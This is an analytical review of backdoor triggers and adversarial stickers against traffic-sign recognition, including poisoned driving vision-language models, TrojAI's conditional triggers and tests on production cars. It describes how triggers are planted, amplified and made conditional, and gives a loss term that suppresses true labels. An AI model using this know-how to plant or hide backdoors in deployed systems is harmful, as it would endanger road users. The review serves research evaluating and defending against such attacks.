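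In their one physical test, they stuck a standard yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The tampered network labelled the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence, so a network trained on pasted squares can also be triggered by a real piece of paper. But 95% is the network's score for a single picture, not a success rate, and one photograph can't show whether the trigger still works when the distance, angle or light changes.

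### Neurons that respond only to the trigger

Gu and colleagues then looked inside the networks for traces of the second rule. In the digit networks, some filters in the first layer, which picks out small local patterns, were dedicated to detecting the trigger. They found no such filters in the road sign networks, possibly because signs and stickers appear at many sizes and angles, so recognising the trigger takes several layers.

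The traces were in the last convolutional layer, the final stage of pattern detection before the network assigns a label. In the network trained to give random labels, three groups of neurons in this layer were active when the yellow square was present and inactive otherwise. The square had no visible effect on the average activity of the other neurons. A clean test set never activates the three groups, which is one reason Gu and colleagues suggest inspecting parts of a network that stay inactive during testing.

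The position of these neurons becomes important when a customer adapts a ready-made network to a new task. A common shortcut is to keep the convolutional layers, which detect generally useful shapes, and retrain only the layers after them. Gu and colleagues did this with clean pictures of Swedish signs in five categories, starting once from the honest American network and once from a tampered one:

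| Swedish network | Clean signs | Signs with the yellow square |
|---|---|---|
| From the honest network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| From the tampered network | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| From the tampered network, trigger neurons amplified 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| From the tampered network, trigger neurons amplified 100 times | 59.4% | 30.8% |

The square lowered the retrained tampered network's accuracy by 13.3 points and the untampered one's by 2.5. The same three groups of neurons still responded to the square. But the damage was far smaller than in the original network, probably because the new final layers had been trained only on clean pictures, which did not activate the trigger neurons, and so had no consistent output when those neurons became active.

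The last two rows show what an attacker gains by multiplying the input weights of those neurons before publishing the network. The 25% drop in accuracy in the paper's abstract comes from the version amplified 20 times. Amplification also lowers clean accuracy, so a stronger trigger makes the customer more likely to reject the network.

This attack depends on people using networks from strangers, so Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular source of ready-made models. Twenty-two of its listings had no checksum, a digital fingerprint that lets users confirm that a file is the one its author published. One well-known model had a checksum that did not match its file, and none of the 24 comments under it mentioned the mismatch. Gu and colleagues suspected an innocent update rather than an attack, but a file swapped by an attacker would have caused the same mismatch.

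### From pasted squares to real objects

Wenger and colleagues ran a much larger physical test, on face recognition. They took 3,205 pictures of ten volunteers with and without seven everyday objects, including sunglasses, a bandana, dot stickers and earrings. When marked pictures made up a quarter of the training data, six of the seven objects caused one widely used network to give the attacker's label at least 98% of the time. Earrings worked 69% of the time.

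The researchers traced the failure to the trigger's position. The network relied on the centre of the face and was much less sensitive to its edges, where earrings hang. An attacker can therefore choose the trigger's appearance freely but has less choice about its position. In a smaller test on everyday objects, a yellow smiley sticker worked more than 90% of the time.

Backdoor triggers have worked less reliably on detectors than on classifiers. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, credit Doan, Nguyen and colleagues with showing that detectors trained on digitally pasted triggers respond less reliably to real ones. In *drive by fly by* (2024), Doan's team released a data set for testing how surroundings affect such attacks. Videos on the team's demonstration page, *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors*, show a tampered detector misreading real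 stop, keep-left and T-junction signs as 110 km/h signs.

Dunnett and colleagues also found a flaw in how researchers had been counting successful attacks. A detector can put two boxes around the same sign, one with the attacker's label and one with the true label. Earlier studies counted this as a success because the attacker's label appeared. Dunnett and colleagues therefore also report the share of marked signs for which the detector still gives the true label.

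Their own attack adds a penalty to the training of the detector, for every predicted box that overlaps a marked sign:

penalty = −log[ 1 − σ(z − τ) ]

Here z is the box's score for the true label, τ is a threshold, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The penalty is about 0.02 when z is 4 below the threshold, 0.69 when z is at the threshold, and about 4 when z is 4 above it, so training strongly discourages a confident correct answer whenever the mark is present. Adding this term requires control of the training itself, as in the outsourcing scenario, so an attacker who can only slip pictures into the training data cannot do it.

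The trigger was a blue square. The researchers trained four detectors on pictures with pasted squares and then tested them on photographs of real signs with real ones. The table compares the new attack with BadDet, an older method that only poisons the data. The figures are averages over three fixed positions of the square, in per cent:

| Detector and attack | Attacker's label, pasted square | Attacker's label, real square | True label still reported, pasted square | True label still reported, real square |
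|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS, BadDet+ | 96.4 | 85.2 | 6.8 | 44.4 |
| Faster R-CNN, BadDet+ | 97.8 | 89.8 | 4.1 | 26.8 |
| DINO, BadDet+ | 95.7 | 81.5 | 2.0 | 18.5 |
| YOLOv5, BadDet+ | 92.0 | 67.7 | 7.5 | 30.9 |
| Faster R-CNN, BadDet | 95.7 | 94.1 | 85.7 | 99.0 |

By the usual measure, the older attack on Faster R-CNN was the most successful of the five on real signs. But the detector also reported the true sign 99% of the time, so it gave both labels in at least 93% of cases. The rest of the car's software would then determine which label the driver sees. The new attack suppressed the true label much better on pasted squares but lost part of that advantage on real ones. On YOLOv5, the new attack did worse than the older one by both measures.

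When Dunnett and colleagues trained the detectors to miss marked signs altogether, the attack succeeded 93% to 98% of the time with digitally pasted squares and 60% to 85% of the time with real ones. Digital tests of planted triggers in detectors can therefore considerably overstate the physical effect, as they did for the first computed stickers.

*FIGhost* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports higher success rates in physical tests with a heart drawn in fluorescent ink. The ink is transparent in normal light and turns red under an ultraviolet lamp, so the attacker can switch the trigger on and off. To prepare the networks for this trigger, the researchers trained them on photographs of hearts in different light and at different distances, plus computer-generated images of conditions in between.

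The tests covered two detectors and two models that answer questions about pictures, each trained on either German or Chinese signs. Across 104 photographs of real signs, between 94% and 100% of attempts to hide a sign, change its label or make a blank board count as a stop sign succeeded. The detectors' average precision on clean signs fell by only 0.14 points.

These photographs were taken in favourable conditions, with the camera and the lamp 5 metres from the sign and ambient light of 1,000 lux, far dimmer than a sunny day. In a separate test, success dropped markedly when the camera was more than 20 metres away, a distance a car at 30 miles an hour covers in about a second and a half. Yuan and colleagues point out that a car acts on a sign only once it is close enough to recognise it. The main results don't include a control that tests an untampered network on the glowing heart.

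Other groups have used ordinary objects as triggers in general-purpose detectors. In *DETOUR* (2026), the trigger is a mug, which the detector learns from several viewing angles and at many sizes and positions. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World* (2025) covers triggers that make a detector overlook the person wearing them. In most of the 19 real-world videos (about 11,800 frames), the attack's success rate was at or near 100% when the attacker had supplied the training data or trained the model. Movement, distance and lighting made little difference.

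### Driving models that combine vision and language

Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model, which answers written questions about camera pictures, for instance by recommending that the car slow down. Ni and colleagues planted triggers in two such models by adding objects to street scenes with an image editor and rewriting the answers with a language model. When shown real photographs of a person holding a red balloon, one of the models recommended sudden acceleration in 92 of 100 cases. On edited test pictures, the attack succeeded 57% to 89% of the time, depending on the object, the action and the model. The models also recommended the attacker's action in up to 3.7% of ordinary scenes, so a long test drive might reveal the attack.

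The visual triggers in two later attacks on such models are weaker than the headlines suggest. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, added faint reflections to a tenth of the training pictures and put long, irrelevant introductions before the matching answers. They aimed to delay the car's decision rather than change it. The introduction appeared in 0% to 46% of triggered cases, depending on the model, the reflected object and the wording. All the reflections were digital.

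Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, combined graffiti on nearby walls with a switch in the language of the question, such as from English to Chinese. On the larger of their two models, the combination succeeded in 90% of cases on average, and the language switch alone succeeded in 95%. Graffiti alone succeeded in only 11.7% of cases on the larger model and 30% on the smaller one. The language switch therefore accounted for nearly all of the effect, and paint on a wall cannot cause that switch. The graffiti was also digital, and the success rate in each setting is a multiple of 5%, which suggests only about 20 triggered test cases per setting.

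Attackers can also tamper with a video world model, which predicts the next few seconds of traffic so that a separate planner can choose a path. The attack in *BadDreamer* (2026) uses training clips in which a yellow delivery rider is visible at first and missing from later frames. The model learns to predict a clear road when such a rider appears, and the planner uses that prediction.

### Retraining on clean pictures

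A customer can train a suspect model further on trusted data, and several of these groups measured how much that helps. Dunnett and colleagues continued training their detectors on 50 or 100 clean pictures, about 2% and 4% of the clean training set. In most cases, the attack that hides signs still worked more than 40% of the time. Ni and colleagues used many more clean pictures on a model that had learned to react to a football. As they increased the number from 600 to 3,000, the attack's success rate generally fell, and at 3,000 it was close to zero.

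The difference probably comes from how much clean data was used and which parts of the model the retraining changed. The Swedish customer in Gu and colleagues' study left the layers with the trigger neurons untouched, whereas Ni and colleagues trained their model further on a set of clean pictures as large as the attacker's set of marked ones. Ni and colleagues consider this impractical as a defence because it takes almost as much work as adapting an untampered model from scratch, which a company buying a finished model wants to avoid.

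## What it means for a trigger to be specific

A trigger is specific when hardly any other sticker would have the same effect. If any dark rectangle across the middle of a stop sign made a network classify the sign as a speed limit sign, the trigger would not be specific. The flaw would be serious, but a tester with black tape would soon find it. How specific a trigger is depends on what counts as an error and which other stickers it is compared with.

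### Activation set and specificity

Three things describe a stickered sign: the pattern p (including its shape, size and colours), its location l on the sign, and the type of sign s. The activation set A of a network f contains every combination that makes the network answer wrongly:

A = { (p, l, s) : f misreads sign s with pattern p at location l }

"Misreads" can mean that the network gives any wrong label, or only the one the attacker wants. The definition also needs a threshold, because hardly any sticker works in every photograph. A reasonable threshold is that the sticker works in at least half of the views in which the network reads the bare sign correctly.

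The set can contain billions of patterns and still be a minute part of all possible ones, so the useful figure is a share. It depends on a distribution D, a rule for drawing patterns, locations and signs at random:

share = probability that a combination drawn from D lies in A

A smaller share means higher specificity. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US research programme TrojAI, defines a similar set for planted triggers. This "backdoor region" B contains all the inputs that a network would mislabel once somebody adds a given trigger. B keeps the trigger fixed and varies the picture, whereas A also varies the trigger.

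### All printable patterns, or the stickers on real signs

Suppose a sticker is a grid of 10 by 10 cells, each black or white. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Suppose also that a network misreads a stop sign whenever at least 95 of the cells are black. About 79 million patterns meet that condition, so the probability that a random pattern causes the error is about 6 in 10²³. By this measure, the trigger is very specific.

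But people do not put random grids on road signs. If 2% of the stickers on real signs are plain and dark, then 2% of them trigger the same flaw in the same network, and cars will meet the error on ordinary streets.

A tester can use the first distribution to judge whether blind guessing would ever find the trigger, and the second to judge whether normal driving would set it off. Neither describes an attacker who uses an optimiser, because the optimiser follows the gradient towards the activation set and can reach it even when the share is practically zero.

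### Narrow in pattern, broad in views

A trigger can be narrow in some dimensions and broad in others. The six dimensions are the sticker's pattern, its colour, its position, the sign it is on, the viewing conditions, and the network that receives the picture.

When a trigger has several independent requirements, their fractions multiply. If a trigger works in only one of eight colours, in one of nine areas of the sign and on one of the 43 types of sign in GTSRB, it works for 1/8 × 1/9 × 1/43, or 1 in 3,096, of the possible combinations. Requiring a particular shape reduces that share further.

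Viewing robustness is a separate measurement. It keeps the sticker fixed and varies the view, whereas specificity varies the sticker, so a trigger can score high on both. The RP2 art stickers worked on GTSRB-CNN in 12 of 15 views, and that figure would be the same whether one other sticker in ten had the same effect or one in a billion. (RP2's graffiti stickers did have a gap, at 5 feet.)

A network can respond to one sticker across many views and still not respond to other stickers. In pixels, a sticker seen from 40 feet and from 5 feet can differ more than two different stickers seen from the same spot. But training on many views can teach a network to treat views of the same sticker alike, as Lu and colleagues suggested.

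An attacker needs the network to respond to the trigger in many frames, because a car's software usually discards a sign that appears in only one. The flaw stays hidden if other objects don't cause the same response. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, which ran TrojAI, notes that a planted trigger can also be something ordinary that is present only when the attacker wants it. Someone who computes a sticker for a network nobody has tampered with doesn't have to hide the flaw, because the developers would probably have noticed if common stickers had the same effect.

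Reese and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to keep a planted trigger narrow. They treat the honest task and the tampered task as two probability distributions over pictures and labels, and show that the distance d between them has an upper limit:

d ≤ (β / Z) · Pr(B)

Pr(B) is the probability that an ordinary picture lies in the backdoor region. β measures how heavily the tampered training over-represents marked pictures, and Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If β = 1 and marked signs almost never occur in normal traffic, d cannot exceed about 0.02 for a trigger that works only on stop signs, assuming these are 2% of all signs. The limit is about 0.5 for a trigger that works on every sign.

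A smaller distance leaves a defender less to detect. The formula assumes an ideal attack, in which tampering changes the answers only for marked pictures. Real tampering also changes the answers for some unmarked pictures, which Reese and colleagues call side-effect inputs.

### TrojAI's made-to-order triggers

TrojAI started in 2020 and needed thousands of networks with known triggers, so that research teams could practise telling them from networks without triggers. For the early rounds, its test team trained networks on invented traffic signs pasted onto pictures of roads. In the August 2020 round, NIST used two kinds of trigger. One was a polygon on the sign, covering 2% to 25% of the image area, which NIST compared to a Post-it note on a stop sign. The other was a filter, such as sepia, that changed the colours of the whole picture.

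That December, TrojAI (2020), in *Round4 Is Now Live*, announced that triggers could now have conditions attached and that one network could contain several. Reese and colleagues put the maximum at four and describe these types:

| Type of trigger | Causes the wrong label | Leaves the label correct |
|---|---|---|
| Global | The patch on any type of sign | No patch |
| Class-conditional | The patch on the chosen type of sign | The same patch on another type |
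| Position-conditional | The patch in the chosen place, such as the lower left | The same patch elsewhere |
| Colour-conditional | The patch in the chosen colour, such as red | The same patch in another colour |
| Whole-image filter | The chosen tint over the entire picture | The picture without the tint |

Each condition limits one aspect of when a trigger works, without limiting the others. To make a trigger class-conditional, so that it works only on certain types of sign, the team also put the patch on other types and kept their correct labels. The network could then match all its training labels only by responding to the combination of patch and sign type.

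The filters are different because they tint the whole picture, so they have no shape or position. A sticker could not do this, though coloured light might come close. The filters were useful to TrojAI because many search methods look for a compact patch.

When the programme moved to detectors, some triggers did not have to be on the sign or object they affected. A patch in the background could change every box of a given class in the picture. In one example, the team put the trigger in the middle of a roundabout, where it could pass for public art. An activation set that includes only stickers on signs would omit these triggers.

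TrojAI also had to distinguish planted triggers from computed patterns. Reese and colleagues point out that a patch that makes a network give a wrong label could be either. The test team therefore tried to make its networks resistant to computed patterns, and NIST's *Round 4 Train Dataset* consists of 1,008 networks trained this way. This training should shrink the part of the activation set that nobody planted, so what remains is more likely to be the trigger.

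### When the same patch does nothing on another sign

In SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*, Kristopher Reese, who managed TrojAI, describes a trigger that consists of a stop sign plus a yellow sticky note. The network classifies a stop sign with the note as a yield sign, but the same note on a yield sign probably has no effect.

This describes a class-conditional trigger well, but the yield sign is a poor test for one, because a global trigger that turned every sign into "yield" would also leave a yield sign's label unchanged. To tell the two apart, a tester has to put the note on a third type of sign, such as a speed limit sign. If the network still reads that sign correctly, the note alone does not determine the network's output.

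This result rules out a patch so conspicuous that the network labels the patch and ignores the sign, like the toaster patch of Brown and colleagues. But even this result does not show that anybody tampered with the network. A computed sticker may also work only on the sign it was designed for. An ordinary sticker that happens to cover the 3 on a 30 km/h sign may also work only there, since a stop sign has no 3 to cover.

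This makes hidden triggers hard to find. A tester could try exactly the right sticker on 42 of the 43 types of sign in GTSRB and still conclude that it is harmless.

### The yellow square and its lookalikes

The yellow square, which NIST also uses as its example of a planted trigger, may not be specific. Price labels and notices can be yellow and roughly square, and whether they would act as triggers depends on how precisely the network has learned the mark.

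A model often learns its planted trigger loosely. *UNICORN* (2023), a method for reconstructing planted triggers, produced patterns that worked even though they only resembled the planted ones. The paper attributes this to inaccuracy in existing attacks, which lets a near copy activate them too. Reese and colleagues likewise expect slight variations of a trigger to work in practice.

Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, found that even patches the attacker never chose can trigger a backdoor. In one demonstration, they trained networks to tell pandas from aeroplanes and planted a backdoor so that a small patch made the networks label a panda "aeroplane". Then, without using their knowledge of that patch, they altered panda pictures until a noise-resistant version of the network mislabelled them, and made new patches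 from the conspicuous spots of colour in the results.

In their experiments, the new patches worked about as well as the planted ones or better. The same procedure did not break unpoisoned networks, so the poisoning caused the broad response. Sun and colleagues conclude that anyone with access to a poisoned classifier can control it, even without knowing the attacker's secret trigger. Their method covers only patches, and a person has to choose the promising spots, so its success depends partly on that person's skill.

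A yellow square planted as a trigger is therefore specific among all printable patterns. It may not be specific among the things people stick on signs, unless the attacker has also trained the network to ignore stickers that only resemble the trigger.

### Plain rectangles that work on several signs

Plain black and white stickers are about as unspecific in pattern as a sticker can be. Etim and Szefer looked for rectangles that would mislead a network on different signs from the same position. They used one Street View picture each of a stop, a yield and a merge sign, and LISA-CNN, which recognised all three without stickers. Their program tried rectangles with sides between 5% and 50% of the sign's size. For each size it searched the area common to all three signs and kept the position that gave the wrong labels the highest average score. These are the scores of the wrong labels for the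 best size of each combination:

| Stickers | Stop | Yield | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One black | 86.85% | 65.44% | 88.42% |
| One white | 37.79% | Read correctly | 90.49% |
| Two black | 60.67% | 55.24% | 75.27% |
| Black, then white | 49.17% | 23.70% | 95.41% |
| White, then black | 67.25% | 58.87% | 87.05% |
| Two white | 25.98% | Read correctly | 91.50% |

The network misclassified the sign in 16 of 18 cases, and in 15 of those it output "pedestrian crossing". The other error was on the stop sign with one white sticker, which it classified as a speed limit of 25. An attacker could cause an error this way but would have little control over which one. The results also suggest that LISA-CNN tends to output "pedestrian crossing" when a block covers part of a sign.

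The best black sticker was conspicuous, measuring 40% by 50% of the sign's size. Etim and Szefer list no success for black stickers with a side of only 5%. White stickers could be smaller, but calling them "universal" overstates their effect. For most sizes of a single white sticker, the average score was close to 32%. That average would result if the network misread only the merge sign, with a score of about 95%, and the other two signs counted as zero.

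These stickers work with a wide range of patterns and on a fairly wide range of signs. It is unknown how precisely they must be placed, because the results give only the best position for each sticker size, not the share of positions that worked. The experiment also used only one digital picture per sign and one network, so it didn't test how the stickers would perform from other distances or on other systems.

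### Patches that wait for a second condition

Some computed patches have no effect until something else happens. *SwitchPatch* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier patch, TPatch, as harmless until a sound disturbs the camera's image stabilisation and blurs the picture. The paper's own patch responds instead to something visible, such as coloured light or an object near the sign. Yuan and colleagues' fluorescent heart is a planted trigger that works in much the same way.

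Jiang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the network recognises the patched sign correctly when the trigger is absent and produces the attacker's intended result when it is present. In digital tests with coloured light, each patch had to achieve a different goal under each of two colours and stay harmless otherwise. The patches did so in 72% to 86% of cases on three sign detectors and in 62% to 96% on five sign classifiers.

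Each extra requirement shrinks the set of patterns that can work. On the ResNet-50 classifier, the two goals succeeded 87.3% and 99.7% of the time when counted separately, but only 65.4% of the time together. The patches also sometimes caused errors without the coloured light, when the classifiers read between 70% and 100% of the patched signs correctly. In a physical test with a nearby object as the condition, the success rate on one detector fell from 95.5% to 51.5% as the object moved further from the sign.

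Unlike most patches, these are designed to work only in a narrow range of viewing conditions. Pattern, location and sign therefore do not always determine the classifier's output, so the definition of the activation set needs a fourth entry for the viewing condition. Without it, an inspector who photographs the sign on an ordinary day will record the patch as harmless.

### Graffiti, dirt and everyday stickers

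Specific triggers would hardly matter if ordinary stickers often caused errors. In *Traffic Sign Classifiers Under Physical World Realistic Sticker Occlusions* (2022), Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues tested ordinary stickers on 11 networks trained on GTSRB. They digitally added the stickers to five types of sign and matched the stickers' brightness, contrast and blur to each picture. They chose the stickers and their positions at random, repeating this 100 times per experiment. Accuracy barely fell, even with five stickers covering up to 20% of the sign.

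The researchers then let a program choose from the same stickers. It tried each one in 100 random positions, kept the most damaging choice, and repeated the process for the next sticker. They put the resulting arrangements on real signs and filmed them from a car approaching from 50 metres, along with stickers made by RP2 and by the method of Brown and colleagues. These are the shares of video frames that the networks still read correctly, in per cent:

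| Sign | No stickers | Everyday stickers, chosen positions | RP2 | Brown and colleagues' patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 97.85 | 0.71 | 29.22 | 100 |
| Yield | 100 | 2.59 | 67.12 | 99.37 |
| Stop | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| No entry | 99.64 | 5.15 | 71.95 | 100 |
| Children crossing | 100 | 0.70 | 1.13 | 99.37 |

So stickers that have almost no effect in random positions can make a classifier fail when their positions are chosen. Bayzidi and colleagues explain this by what the stickers cover. A 30 km/h sign differs from the 20 and 80 signs only in its first digit, and two or three stickers can hide the figures on a children crossing sign. A stop sign has a whole word and a shape that no other sign in GTSRB shares, and nothing in the field test affected it. The trigger therefore works only in certain positions on certain signs, while the design printed on the sticker probably matters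 little. This failure is also less strange than the RP2 failures, because a driver who can't see the 3 doesn't know the limit either.

Bayzidi and colleagues suspect that RP2's partial success came from covering the same features rather than from its computed pattern. They base this on inspecting the results and did not test plain stickers of the same shape in the same places as a control. The field test also covered only two or three networks per sign.

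In *Robustness testing of AI systems*, Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021) seem to reach the opposite conclusion about ordinary stickers. They tested two GTSRB networks with clean accuracies of 99.0% and 97.4%, placing a single generic sticker on each sign and varying its position, size and orientation. They describe the networks' robustness to stickers as very low, whereas robustness to noise, rotation and uniform changes of brightness was at least 93.9%.

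The two results are consistent because they measure different things. Berghoff and colleagues call an image robust only if none of the tested changes produces a wrong label. Suppose 100 signs each have 1,000 possible sticker placements, and exactly one placement per sign causes an error. The robustness score is then 0%, yet a sticker in a random place causes an error only 0.1% of the time. A low score shows that most signs have a weak spot, but not how large those spots are.

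Networks are usually less robust to combined changes in an image than to single ones. In the same tests, 94.7% of images were robust to shifting and 93.0% to a change of scale, but only 85.5% to both together. Berghoff and colleagues trained their networks with very limited resources and expect networks used in cars to do better.

The effects of dirt and fading are harder to measure. In *Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions* (2019), dirt on the camera lens reduced detection performance by as much as half, but lens dirt affects every sign in view. Removing colour from the picture, a rough stand-in for fading, had very different effects on different detectors. The plain yellow square in Gu and colleagues' control test reduced the accuracy of a detector with no backdoor far more than random stickers reduced the accuracy of Bayzidi's networks, so ordinary stickers are closer to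 harmless for some networks than for others.

### Which attacks are narrow, and in what

Finally, a trigger can be specific to one network. A planted trigger is almost by definition, because it depends on tampering with that network. Stickers that cover important features work on many more networks, because hiding a digit, for example, removes information that every network needs. When Bayzidi and colleagues chose sticker positions to mislead one network and then tested the other ten on the same pictures, average accuracy on those ten fell to between 32% and 57%, depending on which network they had started from.

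There is less evidence for computed patterns. Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024) point out in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* that most research on sign classifiers has repeatedly used LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, often with the same black and white patches. Wang and colleagues studied cars sold to the public and found that attacks that worked on one model often failed on others.

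The strongest evidence that a trigger works only with a narrow range of patterns comes from TrojAI's conditional triggers, because the people who trained the networks know which similar patterns the networks were trained not to respond to. For RP2, this narrowness is only inferred, because there is no control with random stickers.

| Attack | Narrow in | Broad in | Not established |
|---|---|---|---|
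| RP2 stickers on a stop sign | Network, to some extent | Distance and angle, with gaps | Pattern, colour, position, host sign |
| Planted yellow square | Network | Pattern, probably | Distance and angle |
| TrojAI's conditional triggers | Network, and the sign, position or colour in the condition | Dimensions without a condition | Performance on real signs |
| Plain black rectangles | None shown | Pattern, host sign | Position, distance and angle, network |
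| Everyday stickers in chosen positions | Position, host sign | Distance, network, probably pattern | Performance with a detector |
| Patches with a second condition | Viewing conditions | None shown | Share of other patterns that would work |

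## What happened on commercially sold cars

Few groups have tested whether computed stickers transfer to production cars, because doing so requires a car, a safe place to drive it and a way to tell what the car detected. In the best-known test, researchers ended up using a strip of tape rather than a sticker with a computed shape.

### Black tape on a 35 mph sign

In February 2020, the security company McAfee announced that two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, had read an altered 35 mph sign as 85. Both used the EyeQ3, an older camera system from the supplier Mobileye.

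McAfee's researchers had started in the laboratory, with a webcam and their own classifier. They computed stickers that made it read a 35 mph sign as 45. They also covered parts of signs and moved the stickers to random places, and the classifier still read the signs correctly. McAfee mentions this comparison only in passing and gives no figures, but the RP2 experiments lacked it.

With four stickers on the sign, the Tesla displayed 85. The researchers then removed stickers to find out when the effect would stop. The car still displayed 85 when the only alteration was a piece of black electrical tape, about two inches long, that extended the middle bar of the 3 in 35. Many people who saw the sign did not notice the change.

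The tape makes a 3 look slightly more like an 8, so the result is mainly evidence that the EyeQ3 read digits badly. It is weaker evidence that computed patterns transfer to cars, because the four stickers may have worked for the same reason as the tape. The tape probably worked only in certain positions and on certain signs, like the everyday stickers that Bayzidi and colleagues put over digits. McAfee does not report what the cars did when the tape was elsewhere on the sign.

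McAfee chose speed limits because cars did not yet brake for stop signs. On these Teslas, the driver could double-tap a lever to set the cruise control to the speed on the sign. This seemed to work only with the first version of the feature. In the demonstration, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the driver braked well before it got there. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* overstates the result, because 50 is the difference between the two limits, not the speed the car gained. McAfee said the problem was not a serious risk to motorists (Fortune, 2020).

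A 2020 car with Mobileye's latest camera did not misread the sign, though McAfee calls its testing of that car very limited. Mobileye said its newer versions could handle such signs. Neither Mobileye nor Tesla had announced plans to fix the older system, which was still in many Teslas. The newest Teslas no longer used Mobileye cameras and did not appear to read signs at all.

### Printed signs on a desert track

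A group at the car electronics company Harman had fooled a production car the year before. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) computed complete speed limit signs instead of stickers. They limited the changes to shades of grey, which could pass for wear or sun damage.

The researchers expected fewer than 5% of their designs to transfer, so they screened them before printing any. They showed about 1,500 designs on a television screen, photographed them from different distances and angles, and ran the photographs through a second classifier that they had not used to compute the designs. About 100 designs fooled this classifier in more than 90% of the views in which it classified the clean sign correctly, and the researchers picked the final set from these by hand. They put the printed signs around a test track in the Negev desert and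 drove past them at 30 to 70 km/h, recording the car's readings from its internal data network.

About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those worked on almost every lap. Some made the sign reader freeze for about a minute, which the researchers had not expected and counted as a success. They counted ignored signs as failures, although getting the car to ignore a sign is the goal of a hiding attack.

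The 40% applies only to designs that had passed the screening, so it does not measure how often an arbitrary computed sign would transfer. Still, the result shows that an attacker can improve the odds by discarding designs that fail on a second network, which requires no access to the target's software.

### Four recent cars and thirty combinations

These early tests each involved one camera system. Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four models from 2023 and 2024 and tested them all the same way. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they call the cars C1 to C4 instead of naming them, but they say the four came from this list of five: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

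Wang and colleagues chose three published hiding attacks that had transferred between research networks in physical tests. These were the detector version of RP2, the method behind the black and white patches; SIB, from *Seeing isn't Believing* (2019); and FTE, from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, which had reported success against one unnamed car. None of the three teams had released its code, so the group rebuilt the attacks. Under the original test conditions, the rebuilt RP2 and FTE came within three percentage points of the published success rates, and the rebuilt SIB succeeded more often than the original (84.5% against 60.5%).

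The researchers computed each pattern for a stop sign and a 25 mph sign, once using YOLO v5 and once using Faster R-CNN. C1 could read only stop signs, C3 and C4 only speed limits, and C2 both. This gave them five sign-reading functions to attack, each with six patterns, for a total of 30 combinations. They drove each car past each pattern three times at 5 mph, on the roof of an empty parking structure on sunny afternoons.

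A hiding attack succeeded if the display failed to show the stop sign before the car passed it, or the speed limit as the car passed. Every car showed the clean signs on every approach.

| Car and function | Successful attacks | Kept a detected sign in memory |
|---|---|---|
| C1, stop sign | 0 of 18 approaches | No |
| C2, stop sign | 6 of 18 | Yes |
| C2, 25 mph sign | 0 of 18 | Yes |
| C3, 25 mph sign | 0 of 18 | Yes |
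| C4, 25 mph sign | 0 of 18 | Yes |

The six successes came from two patterns, RP2 computed on Faster R-CNN and SIB computed on YOLO v5, which each worked all three times. When the researchers swapped the two networks, neither attack worked. The published transfer rates did not predict which attack would fool a car. FTE never worked, although its creators had reported the highest rate of the three attacks, 89.8%. RP2 had the lowest, 18.9%.

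Two of the 30 combinations worked, a rate of 6.67%, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers. The two figures measure different things, since the original papers scored research networks on individual images and Wang and colleagues scored whole approaches to a sign. The 6.67% also averages results from very different cars. Two of the six patterns worked on C2's stop sign function and none of the other 24 combinations worked, so an attacker who knew that C2s used a certain road would have much better odds than 6.67%.

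Stored maps cannot explain the failures, because the signs had just been put up on a car park roof and were not on any map. The group estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it includes sales of all five candidate brands, one of which the group did not test, and assumes that every model of a brand behaves like the one tested.

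Three approaches per pattern are also too few to show much about any single pattern. A sticker that works 63% of the time will still fail three times in a row in about one case in 20 (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). At 95% confidence, a pattern that failed all three times could have a true success rate as high as about 63%, and one that worked all three times could have a rate as low as 37%. Wang and colleagues argue that a few more runs would probably have changed nothing, because the results for each pattern never varied. But six stop sign patterns failed on C1 in all 18 approaches, and even if the six were equally effective, combining their results would only lower the upper limit to about 15%.

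They stopped at three approaches per sign because testing 14 signs that way took over two hours per car. Thirty approaches per sign would have taken at least ten hours, and the light would have changed completely in that time.

### Spatial memorisation

Wang and colleagues suspect that many of the attacks failed because of the cars' memory for detected signs, which they call spatial memorisation. To test for it, they parked the car, held up a sign for one to three seconds and took it away. After 20 to 60 seconds they drove past the place where it had been. C2, C3 and C4 always behaved as if the sign were still there, and C1 never did. Ordinary object tracking, which links detections from one frame to the next, usually drops an object about three seconds after it disappears.

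This memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. Suppose that a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign as it approaches. A sticker that hides the sign with 90% probability each time has to work all ten times, because a single detection puts the sign into memory, so its chance of success is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A poster that the car mistakes for a sign 10% of the time has to work only once, so its chance of success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The poster is therefore more likely to succeed, even though the sticker looks nine times as effective when judged by the share of frames in which each works.

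Wang and colleagues turned this into two formulas. They divide the approach into n stretches of road, and fᵢ is the share of frames in stretch i in which the attack works:

hiding success = product over i of fᵢ^(d / nvt)

appearing success = 1 − product over i of (1 − fᵢ)^(d / nvt)

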